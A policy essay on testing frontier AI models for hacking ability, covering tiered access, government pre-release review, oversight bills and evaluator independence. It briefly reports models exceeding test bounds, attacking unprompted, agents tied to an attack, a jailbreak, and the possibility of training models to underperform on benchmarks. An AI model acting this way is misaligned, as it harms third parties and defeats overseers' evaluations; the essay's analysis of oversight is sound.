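In October, Anthropic merged its access programmes into three tiers. Todd reports that the broadest, Defense Access, is open to regional hospitals, town utilities, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of finding flaws, and that Anthropic aims to answer applicants within days. Red Team Access is for organisations that test networks by attacking them with permission. Specialized Access covers systems such as power grids and aircraft, and Anthropic reviews its applicants with the US government.

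The company tested the tiers with simulated multi-stage attacks. The public version of the model refused at the first prompt every time. With Defense Access, safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50, as many as with no safeguards. The tiers clearly separate defensive work from attacks, but the top two depend almost entirely on vetting users and monitoring what they do. This is a weakness, because the Discord group got in through a contractor.

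The main problem for small organisations is timing. They became eligible for Defense Access six months after the Glasswing launch and more than two months after the weights of Kimi K3 came out. Anthropic had good reason to start with the largest software makers, but it could have offered scans to smaller organisations much sooner, because a scan that returns only patches gives an attacker little to misuse.

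### What a month of head start is worth

VulnCheck has counted 442 flaws found by Anthropic's models and knows of only 2 that attackers have used so far, or about 0.5%. Defenders may have fixed the dangerous ones in time, or attackers may not have wanted these flaws or may not have tried them yet. Todd cites VulnCheck's finding that attackers use AI-discovered flaws at about the same rate as other flaws, which suggests that most of the AI-discovered flaws weren't attractive to them.

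A rough estimate shows which missing number matters most. The value of a month is about

*F* × *u* × *L*

where *F* is the number of flaws that defenders fix on people's machines during the month, *u* is the chance that attackers would otherwise have used a given flaw, and *L* is the average harm when they do. Take VulnCheck's 0.5% for *u*. The open-source dashboard shows about 90 patches a month since April. If everyone installed them, a month of head start would stop attackers from using one flaw every two months or so.

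The partners found about 32,000 flaws a month. If they fixed half of them, the same calculation gives more than 70 a month, well over 100 times as many. That estimate is probably too high, because many of the partners' flaws may be in internal systems that attackers can't reach. But 0.5% may be too low if criminals have a model like Mythos Preview. Nobody can narrow the range much until the partners publish how many flaws they fixed, when they fixed them, and how many customers installed the updates.

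Researchers could measure *u* more directly by giving each new open-weight model the old, unpatched versions of programs that Glasswing partners repaired, then counting how many of the same flaws it finds and exploits. If Kimi K3.1 Pro can exploit a third of those flaws, the repairs closed off attacks that anyone could have made by November. If it can exploit almost none, defenders have more time than they feared. Decoy servers with the old flaws would show whether real attackers were trying to exploit them, and whether attempts rose after each release of weights.

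Anthropic gave some organisations access in April, others in June and others in October. With incident reports from all of them, researchers could also check whether the earlier groups suffered fewer break-ins. They would have to allow for Anthropic having picked the largest and best-staffed organisations first.

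## Who should test, and whether a bad result should stop a release

Developers made most of the important decisions about testing in 2026. Anthropic chose which organisations got Mythos Preview first, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on its own judgement, and AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest range because OpenAI gave it access. How far the public can rely on tests run on these terms depends on who chooses the tester, what the tester can see, who pays, who decides what to publish, and what must happen if the result is bad.

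### Testers who come by invitation

The oldest American arrangement dates from 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give NIST access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that these agreements didn't provide for any public account of the tests and didn't include every frontier developer.

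CAISI, which does the testing for NIST, narrowed the second gap in May 2026 by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But the lack of public information has got worse. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. CAISI and AISI still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, but that was a Chinese model. By November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as tiny, with no permanent leader, and said it no longer published its research.

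The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff now answer informally to a White House office. A government tester doesn't depend on the developer for money, but it can come under political pressure. This is a practical worry for Anthropic, because the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March and the two went to court over it.

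Anthropic and OpenAI have also brought private testers into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what they write, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

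Embedded testers partly answer METR's complaint that testing at release comes too late, because they can look at training and internal use from inside the company. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station at large banks. METR has less power at Anthropic than those examiners have at a bank, because Anthropic can remove its testers and no regulator enforces their findings.

The voluntary arrangements compare as follows, including the federal scheme that President Trump ordered in June 2026:

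| | Who chooses the tester | Access | Who pays | Who may publish | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Company and government agree | Major new models, before and after release | US taxpayers | CAISI, when officials allow it | Company decides |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Not clear | METR, with narrow redactions | Company decides |
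| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | Not clear | The assessors, with redactions and possible delays | Company decides |
| Executive Order 14409 | Government | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | US taxpayers | Government, but the benchmark is classified | Company decides, on paper |

As the last column shows, none of these testers can stop a release, so their influence depends on persuading the company or, where they are allowed to publish, embarrassing it.

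### What the executive order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The text, which is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies until 1 August to design a review with these steps:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold on it.
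2. A developer may ask the government whether a model, including one still under development, crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency, or NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials. A model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
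4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners.

The 30-day review comes before trusted access, so defenders could still get the model well before the public does. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer could offer only three days. The review could also start late. For Mythos Preview, a full 30-day review would have begun on 8 March, almost two weeks after Anthropic's staff started using the model, unless the company had volunteered to start sooner.

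The benchmark measures hacking ability, so a model with modest skills that tends to attack strangers without being asked might not cross the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol shows why that could matter, since it failed Zero Energy but went outside the bounds of another AISI test.

A separate part of the order, on repairs, told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director, in voluntary collaboration with companies. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, calls this companion programme Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate who scans which software, check reported flaws, decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute patches. Anthropic ran into these problems when it scanned open-source software. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the clearinghouse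 in its 2027 budget, and warned that a central store of flaws and model details would attract hackers.

The order also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models "where appropriate". These are the kinds of organisation that Glasswing reached last.

The order says that nothing in its section on models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so a developer can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service lists this as a possible gap in coverage, along with criteria that prove too narrow and reviews that prove too short. Just Security argued that the president couldn't have created a mandatory system by order alone, because the government would need authority from an existing or new statute.

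### The seven-page framework

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported on 3 August that officials had finished the framework on time, but the official it quoted gave no details of the contents. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get those details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. By then, the NSA's deputy director had said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but had not said which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

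*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) describes a letter in which more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. It wants the framework, the names of the companies and the legal basis for the scheme, according to its page on the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects that nobody outside the process can tell how the government decides which ones are fit for release.

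The suit has produced an index but no documents. On 30 October, the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that one record is a seven-page file called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified material, information that other laws protect, and privileged internal documents. The last exemption may be hard to defend for a document that officials have reviewed with companies.

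There is a good reason to keep the benchmark's exact tasks secret. If developers knew them, they could train a model to do badly on them, and foreign hackers could use them as a list of skills worth acquiring. But this doesn't justify hiding how long a review takes, who may see the model, or how a company can challenge a designation. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) similarly argues that some technical details may have to stay classified, but that a company can't plan around a standard it can't see.

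Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies have read the rules, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Allen describes the framework as covering certain models whose developers don't release their code. If that is right, the review leaves out open-source models, which can't be recalled once released.

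The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to how much the scheme depends on the NSA. The agency's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Even good testers make mistakes, as AISI did with its misconfigured router, and people learned of that one only because AISI published it.

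The Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and MIT. They have secure buildings, cleared staff and existing Pentagon contracts, and they don't depend on developers' fees. The centres would assess the models, while federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This would add time to each review, though the Federation thinks the delay is manageable. The centres would be independent of the AI companies but much less independent of the Pentagon, which has its own dispute with one of those companies.

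### Voluntary on paper

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to direct Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, showing that it could restrict a model without a licensing law. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so everyone lost access.

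Anthropic had done what supporters of outside testing recommend. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and private firms had joined Anthropic's staff in attacking Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The directive gave no details, but Anthropic understood that it concerned a narrower jailbreak, which the company had seen used to find a few minor, known flaws. So the government had helped test the model before release, then suspended it three days after launch over someone else's finding.

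This doesn't prove that the order was wrong, because testers can miss things and new evidence can justify a change of mind. A senior official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". But the government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge who was right. The restrictions ended after nineteen days of private negotiation. In return, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 stayed with approved American organisations.

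OpenAI was more cautious with its next launch. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said the government had asked it to. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to everyone else, so the programme was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from the political right.

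Two cases are weak evidence for a system, and OpenAI had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Still, a company that has watched a competitor lose its main product within hours will hesitate before refusing a request. In the Center's strongest example of what could go wrong, which is hypothetical, an administration secretly names one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the other's. Published criteria for trusted partners would make that much harder.

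Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, or whether a participating developer may share a model with a foreign government. The second question matters to AISI, which has done some of the most informative public tests of American models.

### Bills that would compel

The most developed proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on larger developers.

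A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Once a year it would hire an independent auditor to check whether it had followed the framework. The developer and auditor couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days.

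This audit checks whether a company kept its promises, which doesn't help much if the promises are weak. The bill therefore adds a second outside check for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. A licensed "independent verification organisation" would judge whether their safety measures are good enough, for both internal use and released models. It would report at least every six months to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold a bad report. It would also have to describe any limits on its access.

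Neither duty requires an outsider to finish testing a model before its release. The developer must publish the results of its own risk assessments by launch day, and explain how it uses outsiders. If a company releases a model at a random moment between two six-monthly reports, the next scheduled report is three months away on average. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in under five months, less than the gap between two reports. The bill partly makes up for this delay by requiring a supplementary report within seven days if the verifier decides that new capabilities have invalidated an earlier favourable finding.

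The bill would also give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which includes loss of control of a model. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, so on a natural reading its report would have been due by 23 July. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and a company that wanted to disclose 27 incidents instead of 80 would probably argue about the definition.

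The power to stop a model is in section 8. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or deployment if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The procedure has several stages:

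- The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. It lasts up to 45 days.
- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
- The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with a written finding, and renew it if the facts still justify it.
- A court in Washington can review the final order. It can't review a provisional one first, except on constitutional grounds.

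Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

These rules would have given Anthropic only limited help in the Fable 5 case. The suspension lasted nineteen days, so a provisional order could have covered all of it before a judge could normally review it. But Congress would have received the order and its preliminary basis within three days, and the Secretary would have had to argue that a billion-dollar disaster was imminent. A jailbreak that exposed a few known flaws would hardly have met that standard.

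The bill also makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could get around this by citing a lesser risk. The Fable directive gave no specific reason, so it's unclear whether the clause would have prevented it.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. It would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Because the ban depends only on taking part, a developer that cooperated could still release a model that did badly in the tests.

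The Congressional Research Service also mentions a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models. The FRONTIER Act is later and more detailed.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the government act first and defend itself later, while Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until a judge agrees to block it. After its experience in June, Anthropic had an understandable reason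 to prefer its own approach, but a few weeks in court is a long time if the danger is imminent.

*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes two new California laws. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and sets a date of 1 January 2028. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither law includes a power to shut down a model. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for auditing, transparency or incident reporting, so it could make much of this work redundant before it starts.

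### What Europe asks for

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) comes closest to a general requirement for outside tests before release. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to assess severe risks before putting a model on the European market, and to have qualified independent evaluators do part of that work.

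A company can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. The second is when the company looked for qualified evaluators early and couldn't appoint any, in which case it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while there are so few good testers, but it also means that more models can go without outside testing when testers are busy.

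The company still chooses the evaluator and makes the release decision. If the European Commission disagrees, the AI Act lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine one that refuses. The legal position in the three most relevant cases is this:

| | Outside audit | Outside test before release | Government power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yearly, plus assessments at least every six months for the largest developers | Not required | Yes, if catastrophe is imminent |
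| S. 2938 (bill) | No separate audit | Required, by a federal programme | Only if the developer doesn't take part |
| EU code and AI Act | No yearly audit | Required of signatories, with exceptions | Yes, including recall |

For open weights, a recall could only stop further distribution.

### Goodwill or a gate

The case for voluntary testing is that companies will show more to a tester they trust. OpenAI gave AISI access that few companies would give an agency that might use its findings in court. The Atlantic Council argues that companies may stop disclosing information to CAISI if a disclosure can trigger enforcement. It wants CAISI to lead the evaluations, and the Commerce Department's export bureau to restrict a model only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. The criteria for review shouldn't depend on what companies choose to reveal, because that would penalise the more open ones.

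Testers can depend least on a company's goodwill when they find a serious problem. The company loses nothing by inviting testers who confirm that its model is safe. But if they find a serious problem in the week before a launch, it can shorten their access next time, ask them to delay publication or choose someone friendlier. No public evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic has treated an embedded tester this way, but both arrangements are only weeks old. A tester who hopes to be invited back may also soften a report without being asked.

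A mandatory rule stops a company from refusing to be tested, but it doesn't make the tester independent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them. Those agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Very few AI companies would meet the $10 billion threshold, so a verifier that lost one client might lose much of its income.

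The bill tries to limit this danger. A verifier must show that it is independent of the industry, and can lose its licence if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the market was working. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone. Perhaps no firm would take the job without that protection, but it leaves a careless verifier with only its licence and reputation to lose.

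A government gate avoids the problem of fees but needs enough people. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, observes that a gate with a deadline binds only as far as the agency can keep up. Suppose an agency has two teams, and each takes 30 days to review a model. Together they can finish about 24 reviews a year. If developers submit 36 models, 12 will be left over. What happens to them depends on how the law treats a missed deadline:

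| If the deadline passes | Result after one year |
|---|---|
| The developer may release | A third of the models go out without a full review |
| The developer must wait | The last model in the queue waits about six months |

The first rule makes the gate a formality for some models, and a developer could improve its chances by submitting when the agency is busiest. The second penalizes careful and careless developers alike, and gives rivals in other countries time to catch up. Hiring a third team would solve the problem in this example, but CAISI is tiny and can't easily match the salaries at the companies whose models it tests. An agency could also use its teams better by reviewing only models with a large jump in capability, provided that someone reliable decides which models those are.

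Not all developers oppose mandatory rules. LaCasse reports that OpenAI was lobbying Congress in September for mandatory national safety requirements. A company that already pays for extensive testing has a commercial reason to want its competitors to pay too, and a large company can absorb the cost more easily than a small one. These incentives don't make the proposal bad, but legislators should expect OpenAI to prefer rules that resemble what it already does.

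### What should follow a bad result

In practice, bad results have usually changed how a company released a model, as when OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking functions. The exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which was shelved.

A law could instead require that any model above a certain score stay private. This would be simple to enforce, but it would give developers a reason to run short, cheap tests, since a high score would block a launch. The rule would work only if outsiders ran the test and had a legal right to enough access. Even then, it would treat all dangerous models alike, although Astra poses a smaller risk when its functions are restricted.

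Conditions on a release can match the problem more closely. If a hosted model is very good at hacking but its safeguards hold, the developer can limit its hacking functions to vetted defenders and give software makers time to patch. If the safeguards fail, the developer should fix them before launch, which may take only days. If the model attacks strangers without being asked, holding it back makes much more sense. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict a model for particular users, purposes or channels, or until the developer adds a named safeguard. But the Act's high threshold could exclude a model that enabled many $5 million attacks on hospitals, because the model might never create a risk of $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

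Conditions on release can't do much to control open-weight models, so the practical choice is whether to publish the weights. A government that wants the power to block any release should want it for these models, and would have to use it before the files go online. In principle, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could stop an American developer from publishing. They would be of little use against a company in Beijing with no American assets to fine. If Protect Democracy's description is right, the existing federal review doesn't cover open models from either country.
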